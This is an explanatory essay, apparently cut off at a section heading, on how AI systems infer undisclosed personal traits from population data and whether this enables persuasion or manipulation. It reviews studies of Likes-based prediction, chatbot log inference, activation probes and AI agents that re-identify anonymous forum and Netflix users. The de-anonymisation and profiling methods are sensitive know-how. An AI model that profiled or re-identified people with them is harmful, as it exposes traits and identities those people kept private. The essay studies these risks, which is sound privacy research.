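# Inferring People's Traits from Other People's Data, and What It Means for AI Persuasion and Manipulation

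## What is population-level inference, and how could it give someone power over a person?

Population-level inference means guessing a trait of one person from patterns in data about many other people. The trait can be anything the person has kept private, such as their income, their religion, an illness or a gambling habit. People made such guesses long before computers. Mühlhoff (2023) points out in *Predictive privacy* that bank advisers judged borrowers by stereotype, as recruiters did job applicants. With AI, a company that has built a model to make these guesses can apply it to millions of people at almost no extra cost.

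This raises two worries that people often confuse. One is about privacy, since strangers may learn things that a person chose not to tell them. The other is about power, since someone who knows a person's weaknesses may find that person easier to influence. The second does not automatically follow from the first, because a system could be very good at guessing that someone is lonely and still be no better at persuading them than a generic message.

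### Contributors, a model and a target

The process has three parts. The contributors are the people whose data the patterns come from. The model holds the correlations among their traits, and it can be as simple as a table of percentages or as complicated as a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The target is the person somebody makes a guess about, who need not be a contributor. A cue connects the target to the pattern by being something observable, such as a phrase, a purchase or a friend, that is correlated with the trait. Researchers call this process attribute inference.

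In *The Predictive Privacy Project*, Mühlhoff gives an example from Facebook. Suppose only 5% of its 2.8 billion users state their sexual orientation on their profiles. The company then has both the stated orientation of 140 million people and the pages they have "liked". It can train a model on those people to predict orientation from likes, then run the model on everyone else, including users who deliberately left the field blank. The model would work just as well if the company first removed every identifying detail from the training data, because training requires only each person's likes paired with their orientation.

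Cues come in many forms. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) describes two early examples. In 2009, researchers inferred Facebook users' sexual orientation from their social networks. In the other case, an American retail chain worked out that a teenage girl was pregnant because her shopping resembled that of other pregnant women. With language models, the cue can be a single phrase. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 an online comment complaining about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". The model placed the commenter in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. The contributors in this case were everyone who had written about Melbourne's traffic in text that reached the training data, and none of them had to know the commenter.

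### The survey example

In a hypothetical survey, 10,000 people answer questions about gambling and share their browsing histories. Five hundred of them have a gambling problem, and 200 of those 500 show a certain browsing pattern. Of the other 9,500 people, 475 show it too.

| | Shows the pattern | Does not show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling problem | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| No gambling problem | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
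| Total | 675 | 9,325 | 10,000 |

An advertiser can use these figures to estimate the chance that a target who never answered the survey has a gambling problem. Before anyone looks at her browsing, the best estimate is the base rate, the share of the whole population with the trait, which is 500 in 10,000, or 5%. Once the advertiser sees that she shows the pattern, the estimate rises to about 30%, because 200 of the 675 contributors who show it have the problem.

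Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer and shows how it depends on the starting odds and the likelihood ratio. The pattern appears in 40% of people with the problem (200 of 500) and 5% of people without it (475 of 9,500), so the likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 5, or 8. The odds that a person has the problem start at 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 8 makes them 8 to 19, which is a probability of 8 in 27, or 29.6%.

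The guess is much better than nothing but still more likely to be wrong than right. Of every 675 people who fit the pattern, 475 have no gambling problem, and 300 of the 500 people with a gambling problem don't fit it. The calculation also assumes that the target comes from a population like the one surveyed. If she lives somewhere with a base rate of 1%, the same cue with the same likelihood ratio raises her probability of having a gambling problem to only about 7.5%.

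The 30% figure describes a group, so an advertiser or lender who acts on it is guessing about her as an individual. Mühlhoff calls this step from group to individual the "prediction gap", and he argues that the wrong does not depend on the guess being correct. That seems right, at least for decisions such as credit, because a lender who turns away everyone with the pattern treats the 475 unjustly as well as exposing the 200.

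Gambling is a realistic choice of trait. A self-described problem gambler, known in court as RTM, sued the British firm Sky Betting and Gaming over its use of his data and the marketing it sent him. He won in the High Court in January 2025, but the firm won its appeal, and the case is going back to the High Court, according to SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026). The appeal judges held that the earlier judge was wrong to find the firm's profiling of him for marketing necessarily unlawful, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre* (2026). The firm had records of RTM because he was its customer, whereas the woman in the survey example has given the advertiser only her browsing pattern.

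### Memorisation, re-identification and theft

Three other privacy problems resemble population-level inference but work differently. One is memorisation, in which a model stores and repeats specific records from its training data. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested an older open model, Pythia-6.9b, on 483 pieces of personal information (email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses). When given the text that came just before each one, the model reproduced the information exactly in 13.6% of cases. Memorisation can only expose people whose details were in the training data, whereas a model can infer traits from any text it is given, as Staab and colleagues stress.

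Re-identification means working out who an anonymous person is, rather than what they are like. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the directly identifying details, and asked an AI agent with web access to name them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their LinkedIn profiles are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Re-identification often relies on inference, since the agent first builds a profile of the person's job, location and interests and then searches for someone who fits. In the survey example, by contrast, the advertiser may already know who the target is and want to know whether she gambles.

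Theft is the most familiar of these problems. In July 2025 Flutter Entertainment, which owns the bookmakers Paddy Power and Betfair, announced a breach that may have exposed the data of up to 800,000 customers, according to Irish America's *Paddy Power and Betfair data breach could affect nearly a million customers* (2025). The exposed data included email addresses and activity on individual betting accounts, as TechRadar's *800,000 users at risk after hack at betting giants* reported, so anyone who holds those records can tell who gambles without having to infer it.

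Population-level inference differs from all of these because the guess would come out the same even if the data had never included the target's own record, as in the survey example. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), which examines web-search data prepared for sharing under the EU's Digital Markets Act, makes a similar distinction. It argues that anyone assessing the risk of such a release has to separate what the release reveals from what people could already infer from population patterns. Even differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that masks whether any one person's record was in the data, leaves those patterns usable.

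Experts disagree about whether a guess that passes this test invades anyone's privacy. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), 11 of 13 specialists agreed that meaningful disclosure can only happen to people who are in a dataset, and that accurate predictions about outsiders belong to a broader ethical discussion. One disagreed and one was unsure. Mühlhoff, by contrast, argues that predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will violates their "predictive privacy" if it could lead to unequal treatment. The disagreement matters in practice because an assessor who counts only disclosure about people in the dataset will report no problem for the woman in the survey example.

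### Persuasion and manipulation

A guess about a person gives someone power over them only if someone uses it. An insurer can use one to raise a price, or a lender to refuse a loan, without talking to the person. Whether a guess also helps someone change the person's mind is more contested.

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation influences a person by exploiting their weaknesses or deceiving them, rather than by giving them reasons. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, describes manipulation as a form of power because it gets people to do what they were not initially inclined to do. King (2026), in the Google DeepMind article *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts an AI model that gives a person facts that help them make a good healthcare decision with one that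 uses fear to push them into a bad one.

Few people would argue about that pair. Most real cases are harder. Suppose a casino's chatbot sees that a target shows the browsing pattern and, late at night, offers her a bonus that expires in ten minutes. Every word of the offer is true. Has the casino manipulated her? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out several rival theories, and they give different answers:

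- If manipulation is hidden influence, it depends on whether she realises why the offer reached her.
- If manipulation is trickery, a truthful offer may pass, unless the deadline stirs up an urgency that the situation does not warrant.
- If manipulation is pressure short of coercion, the deadline itself is the problem.
- If it includes playing on a supposed weakness, as the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, the casino has manipulated her, and the guess about her gambling is what made it possible.

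Each theory also has other problems. A teenager who openly nags for a new phone tricks nobody, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body appeal to emotion, but it is not obvious that they manipulate anyone. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, concludes that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of manipulation. The definition above is close to Rudinow's, which suits this topic because an AI system might infer people's weaknesses. Its drawback, noted in the Encyclopedia for all theories of this type, is that joining two tests with an "or" does not explain why behavior that meets either test is manipulation.

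The dispute affects how to read experiments. A study of whether people changed their minds measures persuasion, but that alone doesn't show whether the means were fair. In nine studies with over 10,000 participants, Google DeepMind's researchers therefore measured how often a model tried manipulative tactics separately from whether it changed what people thought or did. King's definition of harmful manipulation is narrower than the one above because it requires the resulting choice to be harmful. It would exclude a chatbot that frightened someone into a sensible medical check-up.

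### From inference to influence

Many writers move quickly from inference to influence. Tech Policy Press' *AI privacy and the hidden architecture of harm from inference* warns that the ability to infer adds to technology companies' power to profile people, predict what they will do and shape it for profit. Mühlhoff sees a high risk of manipulation when companies combine prediction with constantly updated nudges. On an AI safety forum, the post *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* argues that people might shield their minds against manipulation by AI if they limited the information that others can tie to them. Behind these warnings lies an argument with four links:

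1. AI systems can infer traits that a person never disclosed.
2. This ability improves as models become more capable.
3. The target cannot block the inference.
4. Inferred traits make attempts to influence the target stronger.

If all four claims are true, whoever runs the most capable models gains increasing power over people who have told them nothing. But any one of the claims could be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

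The best supported of the four claims is that AI systems can infer at least some undisclosed traits. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model read 240 synthetic conversations and got 76.5% of 2,166 personal attributes right on its first guess. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), which used data from real phones, found that a model's inferences about users were sometimes wrong, but often more accurate and more specific than the advertising industry's. Some of the inferences concerned people close to the user. Neither study shows that AI can infer anything from anything, a belief that *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) challenges, and some traits may leave no usable cue.

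Inferences could also stop improving as models become more capable. In the survey example, no model can raise the estimate above 30% from that one browsing pattern, because the pattern carries no more information. A better model can help only by finding more cues or by drawing finer distinctions within the existing ones.

People may struggle to block the inference because they seem to be bad at anticipating it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from snippets of text, and they did only a little better than chance. Still, the right tools may block even inferences that people find hard to anticipate. If the woman in the survey example could hide her browsing, the advertiser would be back at 5%, unless hiding it was itself a cue.

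The claim about influence is the easiest to assume and needs the most care, because a guess about someone's trait can help an advertiser in two ways. First, it can help the advertiser find people. A casino that wanted to reach 200 people with a gambling problem would have to message about 4,000 people at random, but only 675 if it picked those who show the pattern. That saves money but doesn't make the message more convincing. Second, the advertiser can personalise what the AI system says to suit the trait. Experiments can test whether this makes the system more persuasive, and they don't require inference, because researchers can give a persuader traits that people have reported about themselves.

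Inference and persuasion can each cause harm without the other. Even if accurate inferences about a person don't help anyone influence her, she may still pay more for insurance because of a guess she never hears about. If AI systems turn out to be highly persuasive while knowing nothing about the people they talk to, manipulation is a real danger, but hiding personal data will do little to prevent it.

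## How does an AI system infer traits that a person never disclosed?

The survey example used one cue and a four-cell table, but real systems combine thousands of cues. Language models have also changed where the correlations come from.

### Predicting traits from Facebook Likes

The classic study of the older method is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). It used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, who also shared their profiles and, in some cases, took personality tests or answered surveys.

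The researchers started with a huge table that had a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 things people had Liked. A cell held a 1 if the person had Liked the thing and a 0 if not. They then compressed the columns into 100 "components" with singular-value decomposition, a technique that finds groups of columns that tend to go together. (For a few traits with little data they kept only 30.) Finally, they ran a regression for each trait. For age, the formula was

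age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where the Cs are a person's scores on the components, and the regression picks the α and βs that best fit people whose age is known. For yes-or-no traits they used logistic regression, which turns a similar sum into a probability. They always tested the formula on volunteers whose answers had played no part in fitting it.

The model correctly distinguished gay men from straight men in 88% of cases, Democrats from Republicans in 85%, and Christians from Muslims in 82%. It was much less accurate at predicting whether someone's parents had separated before the person turned 21 (60%).

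These percentages are values of a measure called the area under the curve, or AUC, not the share of people the model labelled correctly. The 88% means that if you pick one gay man and one straight man at random, the model has an 88% chance of giving the gay man the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%.

The AUC doesn't depend on how common a trait is, so a fairly high AUC can coexist with many false positives. In the survey example, 70% of the people who show the browsing pattern have no gambling problem, yet the pattern's AUC is 67.5%. That is the chance that the pattern, with a coin toss to settle ties, correctly identifies which of two people has a gambling problem when only one does. There is a 38% chance that only the person with the problem shows the pattern (0.40 × 0.95). There is a 59% chance that both or neither show it, and a coin toss gets half of those pairs right, which adds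 29.5%. The total is within the range of 65% to 73% that Kosinski and colleagues reported for relationship status and the use of alcohol, drugs and cigarettes.

The Likes that predicted a trait often had no obvious connection to it. Liking curly fries, for example, was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker but more popular cues, such as Liking Britney Spears. Even a single Like predicted traits better than chance, and each additional Like improved accuracy by less than the one before.

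This method is limited because each trait needs its own set of people who have already revealed it. Only 766 volunteers had said whether their parents stayed together, and only 856 had answered the question about drugs. A regression fitted to predict drug use doesn't help predict religion, and it can't infer anything from a long email by someone who has Liked nothing.

### What language models changed

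During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Many authors mention details about themselves, such as being a nurse or living in Leeds, and the model predicts their text better if it learns how nurses or people from Leeds tend to write. It learns such correlations for a vast number of traits, without researchers labeling the authors or choosing the traits in advance. A user can then ask the model to guess a person's traits.

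Suppose that someone sends a chatbot this invented message:

> Any tips for staying awake? Third night on the ward in a row, and my youngest has sports day at ten so there's no point going to bed. Then I have to ring the council about the bins.

The writer hasn't stated a job, an age, a country or a gender. Here is what a model could get from it:

- "Third night on the ward" suggests hospital night shifts, since patients rarely ask how to stay awake. A nurse is a better guess than a doctor, because hospitals employ more of them.
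- "My youngest" means more than one child, and a sports day means that this one is at school. The writer is probably in their thirties or forties.
- "Sports day", "ring" and "the council about the bins" all point to Britain.
- Job and country together suggest a rough income.
- The whole message suggests exhaustion, which is the sort of temporary weakness that a manipulator could exploit.

A model might also guess that the writer is a woman, even though the message doesn't mention gender, because most nurses are women.

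The cues for Britain show how several pieces of weak evidence can together become strong. Suppose one in ten of the chatbot's English-speaking users is British, so the odds start at 1 to 9, and that British users are 4 times as likely as others to mention a sports day, 5 times as likely to write "ring" for a phone call, and 6 times as likely to bring up the council and the bins. Any one of these cues alone would raise the probability that a user is British to at most 40%. All three together multiply the odds by 120, to 120 to 9, which is a probability of 93%.

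This sum treats the cues as independent, but an Irish or Australian writer might well use all three, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but it trains on whole passages, so it can learn what cues suggest together as well as separately. The regression on Likes also added up weak cues, but only from a fixed list.

### Guesses from months of ChatGPT use

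An invented message can't show whether inference works on real people, who may reveal little in their writing. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested the idea on complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan shared for payment. Each participant also reported their age, gender and country.

The researchers first had Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, check every message, and they removed any in which the user stated an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. This rule excluded "I am a single mom of two" but not "How do I pay my loan?" They then gave the remaining messages to the same model and asked it to explain its reasoning briefly and guess the user's age bracket, gender and country. They gave it no examples of users whose traits were known, and used the donors'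 answers only to check the guesses.

The table shows F1 scores, averaged across groups and weighted by the size of each group. F1 combines the share of people a model puts in a group who belong there with the share of the group's members it finds. A perfect score is 1. The "trained classifier" is a conventional program that did learn from labelled histories, much as the regression on Likes had.

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Trained classifier | Llama 3.3 |
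|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

So a general-purpose model with no training for the task beat a program built for it, though only narrowly on age. The score for country is less impressive than it looks, because the filter targeted statements about the self. The researchers used place-name tagging software only to count disclosures, so a question about the weather in Lagos could have stayed in. Brazilians also revealed their country by writing in Portuguese. The model was right about gender for 76% of users, but guessing "male" every time would have been right for 66%.

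The model correctly inferred the gender of 73% of users from just the first 5% of their message history, which is 50 messages for someone who has sent 1,000. Its accuracy on country rose from 59% with the first 5% to 81% with the full history, and its accuracy on age rose from 43% to 52%. More text occasionally reduced accuracy. The model correctly identified the country of 94% of Brazilians from the first quarter of their messages, but only 81% from their full history.

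Zaman and Garimella also read 600 of the model's explanations and found four stereotypes in them. Technical topics suggested a man, technical skill suggested a Western country, fluent English suggested the United States, and modern interests suggested youth. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its answer, but the errors fell along the same lines:

- The model found only half of the women. It labelled 165 of the 360 as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women.
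- It got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians, often taking them for Americans or Britons.
- It didn't identify a single one of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

A better model would avoid only some of these mistakes. If most people who ask about Linux are men, "man" is the best guess for anyone who asks only about Linux, and it will be wrong for every woman who does. This is another example of Mühlhoff's prediction gap. Other errors come from applying correlations to the wrong population. Fluent English may be a decent cue that the writer is American in the mostly Western text that models train on, but it's a poor one among professionals in Lagos or Karachi.

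Google and YouTube searches can reveal some traits better than ChatGPT histories do. Among the 212 Indian donors whose histories on all three could be compared, ChatGPT logs gave the best guesses of age, education and voting preference, while YouTube searches were best for religion (0.83) and Google searches for gender and income. Even the best scores for income (0.62) and voting preference (0.52) were modest.

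### Guesses from one conversation or a name

AI systems infer traits far less accurately from a single conversation than from months of messages. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave a strong open model, Kimi K2.6, about 7,500 real conversations one at a time and asked it to infer seven traits of the user. It did better than always guessing the largest group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. On education it scored 33%, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 60%. The researchers turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money, and it might have done better with it on. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that a few lines of chat reveal most of a person's traits.

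What about no text at all, just a name? Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, built a tool that tests what a model associates with someone's full name. In their main experiment, 303 residents of the EU each chose three features from a list of 50, and then judged whether the guesses of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were right. Overall, 45% of its top guesses were. It reached 60% or more on 11 features:

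| Feature | Correct top guesses |
|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 101 of 107 |
| Number of people killed | 7 of 8 |
| Sexual orientation | 51 of 61 |
| Native language | 43 of 56 |
| Eye colour | 39 of 54 |
| Hair colour | 31 of 43 |
| Facial hair | 10 of 14 |
| Awards received | 2 of 3 |
| Languages spoken | 19 of 30 |
| Country of citizenship | 18 of 29 |
| Educated at | 6 of 10 |

Some of these successes are less alarming because the answers are easy to guess. The model presumably got the number of people killed right by answering zero. For sexual orientation, a program that answered "heterosexual" every time would probably have done about as well. Gender and native language, by contrast, can often be guessed from the name itself, since a first name usually reveals gender and a Portuguese surname makes Portuguese a good guess. Accuracy across all features was 50% among participants who thought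 their name gave away their national or cultural background, and 28% among those who thought it didn't.

The model mostly failed when neither the base rate nor the person's name helped. It correctly identified 2 of 45 dates of birth, 2 of 30 occupations, and none of the 47 heights or 9 medical conditions.

Staufer and Morehouse argue that base rates can't fully explain GPT-4o's accuracy, because a model that said "brown" for everyone would fail on people with blue eyes, and GPT-4o did fairly well on them. But the test contained a hint. To protect participants' privacy, the tool sent the model only the first two letters of each true answer, mixed with random pairs of letters, and asked it to complete the word. Given "bl" as the start of an eye colour, almost any model will answer "blue", whatever the name. The researchers corrected for what the model said about an unnamed person, which should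 reduce this effect but may not remove it.

Memorisation may explain some of the rest. The model was right about 61% of the features that participants had seen or put online, and 32% of the others. But gender, the easiest feature, was also one of those most often online, so this gap is weak evidence of memorisation. The researchers also tried 100 made-up names, and GPT-4o's answers were less consistent for those than for the participants, which suggests that it had information to draw on for at least some real people. They acknowledge that they can't tell with this method whether a correct answer came from data about that person or from generalising over many similar people. Base rates, the name and the hint could account for the results on most of the 11 features.

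### Guesses that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, someone asked the model to guess. A chatbot might also guess a user's traits unprompted while answering an ordinary question. Researchers have looked for such guesses in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier built to predict a trait, such as the user's age, from those numbers alone.

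Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Llama 2, an older open model, using conversations in which AI systems played users of a given age, gender, education or social class. The probes then identified those traits in new conversations of the same kind with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier that only counted words and short phrases in the same conversations scored 92% to 98%. The AI systems had written the conversations to reveal the traits, so the traits could be identified from the text alone. Garg concludes that the probes' scores neither establish nor rule out that the model keeps an internal profile of its user.

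Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on 19 real people, and reported 78% accuracy for age, gender and education after six turns of conversation. Guessing "adult, college-educated woman" for everyone would have scored over 80%, because all 19 had at least a college degree, at least 17 fell into the probe's "adult" category (18 to 64), and 11 were women.

Probes trained on artificial cues also generalize poorly. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained its probes on short introductions by users. Holmov, Huang and colleagues built similar probes in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), with F1 scores of at least 0.98 when the message contained an explicit cue but only about 0.4 on natural conversations.

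Holmov and colleagues instead propose a method that starts from the model's own answers. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about the user after each of some 58,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts. They then learned to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers, which they fed into a second copy of the model that had never seen the conversation. If the copy gave the same answers about the user, the 128 numbers must have contained the information. Probes on this compressed profile scored 0.66 to 0.68 on natural conversations. However, they recover what the model would say about the user, which may be false. When Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes to find users' true traits in real conversations, the probes usually did better than chance but scored low.

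Changing a model's profile of a user provides better evidence that the profile affects its answers. Chen and colleagues altered a model's activations along the direction representing social class and asked about travel to Hawaii. The unaltered model had offered direct and connecting flights, but with the user set to low status, it claimed that there were no direct flights. Holmov and colleagues flipped 78% of one model's answers about a chosen trait, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. Their edits also flipped 37% of its answers about other traits, so they were not very precise.

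These edits show that a model's representation of the user can change what it says, but not how much this happens in ordinary use, where the effect seems small. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about what salary to ask for after real conversations, and compared the advice that three open models gave to different social groups. Where the groups differed significantly, the largest gap between any two was at most $571, while the advice could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The main cause was the topic, with higher figures after chats about luxury travel and lower ones after discussions of a job search. Younger users talk about job searches more often, so they can get slightly lower figures even if the model has inferred nothing about their age.

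## Does the ability grow with model capability, and where does it stop?

An AI system can get better at guessing traits in five main ways. A larger model, more time to reason before answering, and training data from more people help it get more out of the cues it has. Search tools and more of the target's history give it new cues. The first three can help only up to a point, because there is a limit, such as the 30% in the survey example, to what any model can get out of a fixed set of cues.

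### Larger and newer models

The best-known evidence on model size comes from a 2023 study in which Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 real Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The models had to guess up to eight traits of each author, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Within Meta's Llama 2 family, accuracy rose with size, from 51% for the version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) to 66% for the version with 70 billion.

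However, the researchers didn't know the Reddit users' true traits. They read the profiles and labelled them by hand, with help from search engines and from the names of the forums, which the models couldn't see. The 85.5% is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. If it had noticed something they missed, its answer would have counted as wrong, so this method can't show whether models have overtaken people. About a quarter of the labels (311 of 1,184) were also in the easiest category, where the text mostly stated the trait directly. GPT-4 did well on harder cases too, getting 78% right at the middle level of difficulty and 69% at the highest on the five traits for which the researchers give a breakdown.

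The models' clearer advantage over human profilers was that they needed about a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time. Lermen and colleagues make a similar point about re-identification, where their agent cost $1 to $4 per person. In their view, models mostly use the same signals that a skilled investigator would, but investigating most people by hand was never worth the time.

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 525 synthetic texts. Larger models tended to do better within a family, most clearly in Llama 2 and Qwen3, but not consistently across families. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters did much worse than several smaller models, and Gemma 4 with 12 billion beat Qwen3 with 14 billion. Models trained on more text generally did better, but they were also newer and differed in other ways, so the researchers don't attribute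 the better results to the amount of text alone.

These results call for some caution. The study tested at most two sizes from each model family, so each trend is a line between two points, and all ten models were small by current standards. Gemma 4 also graded free-text answers, including its own.

The link between general ability and trait inference may extend to images. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Tömekçe and colleagues found more capable models inferred private traits from them more accurately.

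But newer models don't always guess better. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The youngest wrote, rather formally, that happiness is a concept with many interpretations, and the oldest wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. The models had to match each answer to a writer's age and gender, which random guessing would get right a third of the time. In a separate test, they had to estimate the ages without being given options. Lee counted an estimate for the teenager as correct if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17.

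| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Correct about the teenager without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

Apart from GPT-4o, these were all leading or near-leading models in mid-2026, yet their scores ranged from almost perfect to slightly worse than chance. The two models with the lowest scores were also among the most confident, so a model's stated confidence is a poor way to identify its good guesses.

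Three texts are too few to show how well these models infer age in general. Lee chose them because they go against stereotype, so a wrong answer may still be a reasonable inference. If formal, cautious writing usually comes from adults, then "adult" is a sensible guess for the teenager's answer, just as "man" is for someone who only asks about Linux. When Lee added a one-sentence hint that writers may adapt their style to their audience, one model's score rose by 21 points and another's became perfect, but the three weakest models didn't detectably improve.

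### Reasoning and search tools

Many recent models can reason in text before they answer. The best evidence that this helps comes from re-identification, which is only indirect evidence about inferring traits. An agent might match a forum account to a LinkedIn profile because both mention the same employer, without inferring anything the person kept private. The two tasks also have different limits. Re-identification can get close to 100% because a few details are often enough to single out one person, while even a great many details may not settle whether that person gambles.

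Besides sending an agent onto the web, Lermen and colleagues ran a more controlled test, in which they tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They measured recall, the share of people found, at 99% precision, meaning that one in a hundred matches was wrong. A method that predates language models had a recall of 0.1%, and a search for similar profiles had a recall of 4.4%. When one language model then picked the best of the search's top 100 candidates and another checked the choice, recall rose to 45.1%.

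Only part of that jump comes from reasoning, because the added step also introduced two models that could compare profiles in detail, which a similarity score can't do. A fairer test keeps the models the same and varies only the second model's reasoning effort. Recall was 36.0% with low effort and 45.1% with high effort. When one wrong match in ten was acceptable, effort made no real difference (55.0% with low effort and 54.2% with high).

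Extra reasoning did help at that standard on a harder task, matching film fans across Reddit communities using only their opinions of films, where high effort raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5%. So it seems to matter most when there is little evidence or the attacker needs to avoid mistakes. None of the trait studies discussed so far varied reasoning effort in this way.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a 2008 attack that identified anonymous Netflix customers from a few of their film ratings. They gave AI agents two to eight of one customer's ratings, with the stars and dates slightly altered, and the agents had to find that customer among 1,000. The agents could run code but couldn't search the web. The table shows the percentage of customers each method found. The classical method has a range because it was run with two settings.

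| Ratings known | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2 | 79.2 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8 | 99.0 | 97.3 |

GPT-5 had a big advantage over the classical method only when two ratings were known. It scored 79.2% against 56.0%, and the gap shrank to 19 points against the classical method's better setting. Claude 4.5 did worse than the classical method with two ratings, and its results varied a lot between samples of customers. With eight ratings, a better model could gain almost nothing.

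The effect of search tools is harder to isolate. Ko and colleagues gave an agent with web access 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006, which they had picked because the users kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Lermen and colleagues' web agent named two-thirds of its targets, but they acknowledge that they can't tell how much of this was due to the model and how much to the search engine. Searching can also give the model new evidence, such as a professional licence or an old news story that the target's own writing never mentions.

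### Longer histories

More text usually means more cues, but the benefit varies by trait. In the ChatGPT logs that Zaman and Garimella studied, a longer history helped a lot with inferring country but hardly at all with gender. Extra text can help much more with re-identification. Lermen and colleagues' method identified 3.1% of the film fans who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

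A longer history might matter more for personality than for simple traits like age and country. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released 27,218 messages from ten people's conversations with an AI companion, which lasted 36 to 120 days per person. Three AI agents read each person's full history and described how that person thinks, feels and makes decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions against a reference drafted from the conversations by AI models and then reviewed by people.

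| System | Share of the reference it found | Share of its entries that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 56% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86% | 59% | 0.70 |

The systems found most of the correct entries, but they also added 70 to 80 unsupported ones for every 100 correct ones. More computation didn't fix this, and Behnam and colleagues conclude that "scale does not close the gap". Claude processed about 30 times as much text as GPT-5.6 and got the same score, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller and cheaper type of model, did as well as both.

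Some of the extra entries might be true. The reference includes only what the conversation supports, so the scoring penalises a correct guess as much as a false one if the conversation doesn't support it. But an insurer or advertiser who used such a profile couldn't tell which guesses were correct. Asking a second model wouldn't help much, because the three systems agreed with one another more than with the reference.

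Two of the ten people wrote or received 73% of the messages, so the study is too small to show how accuracy grows with the length of a history. It does show why older systems struggled with long histories. When a message depended on something said outside the current thread, the furthest message it depended on was typically more than 2,000 messages back. A model that can read 128,000 tokens (mostly words or parts of words) at once would have that message in its input 45% of the time, while one that can read a million would always have it.

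These three systems are among the newest with published results on inferring people's traits. No published study appears to cover the flagship models released in November 2026.

### More contributors

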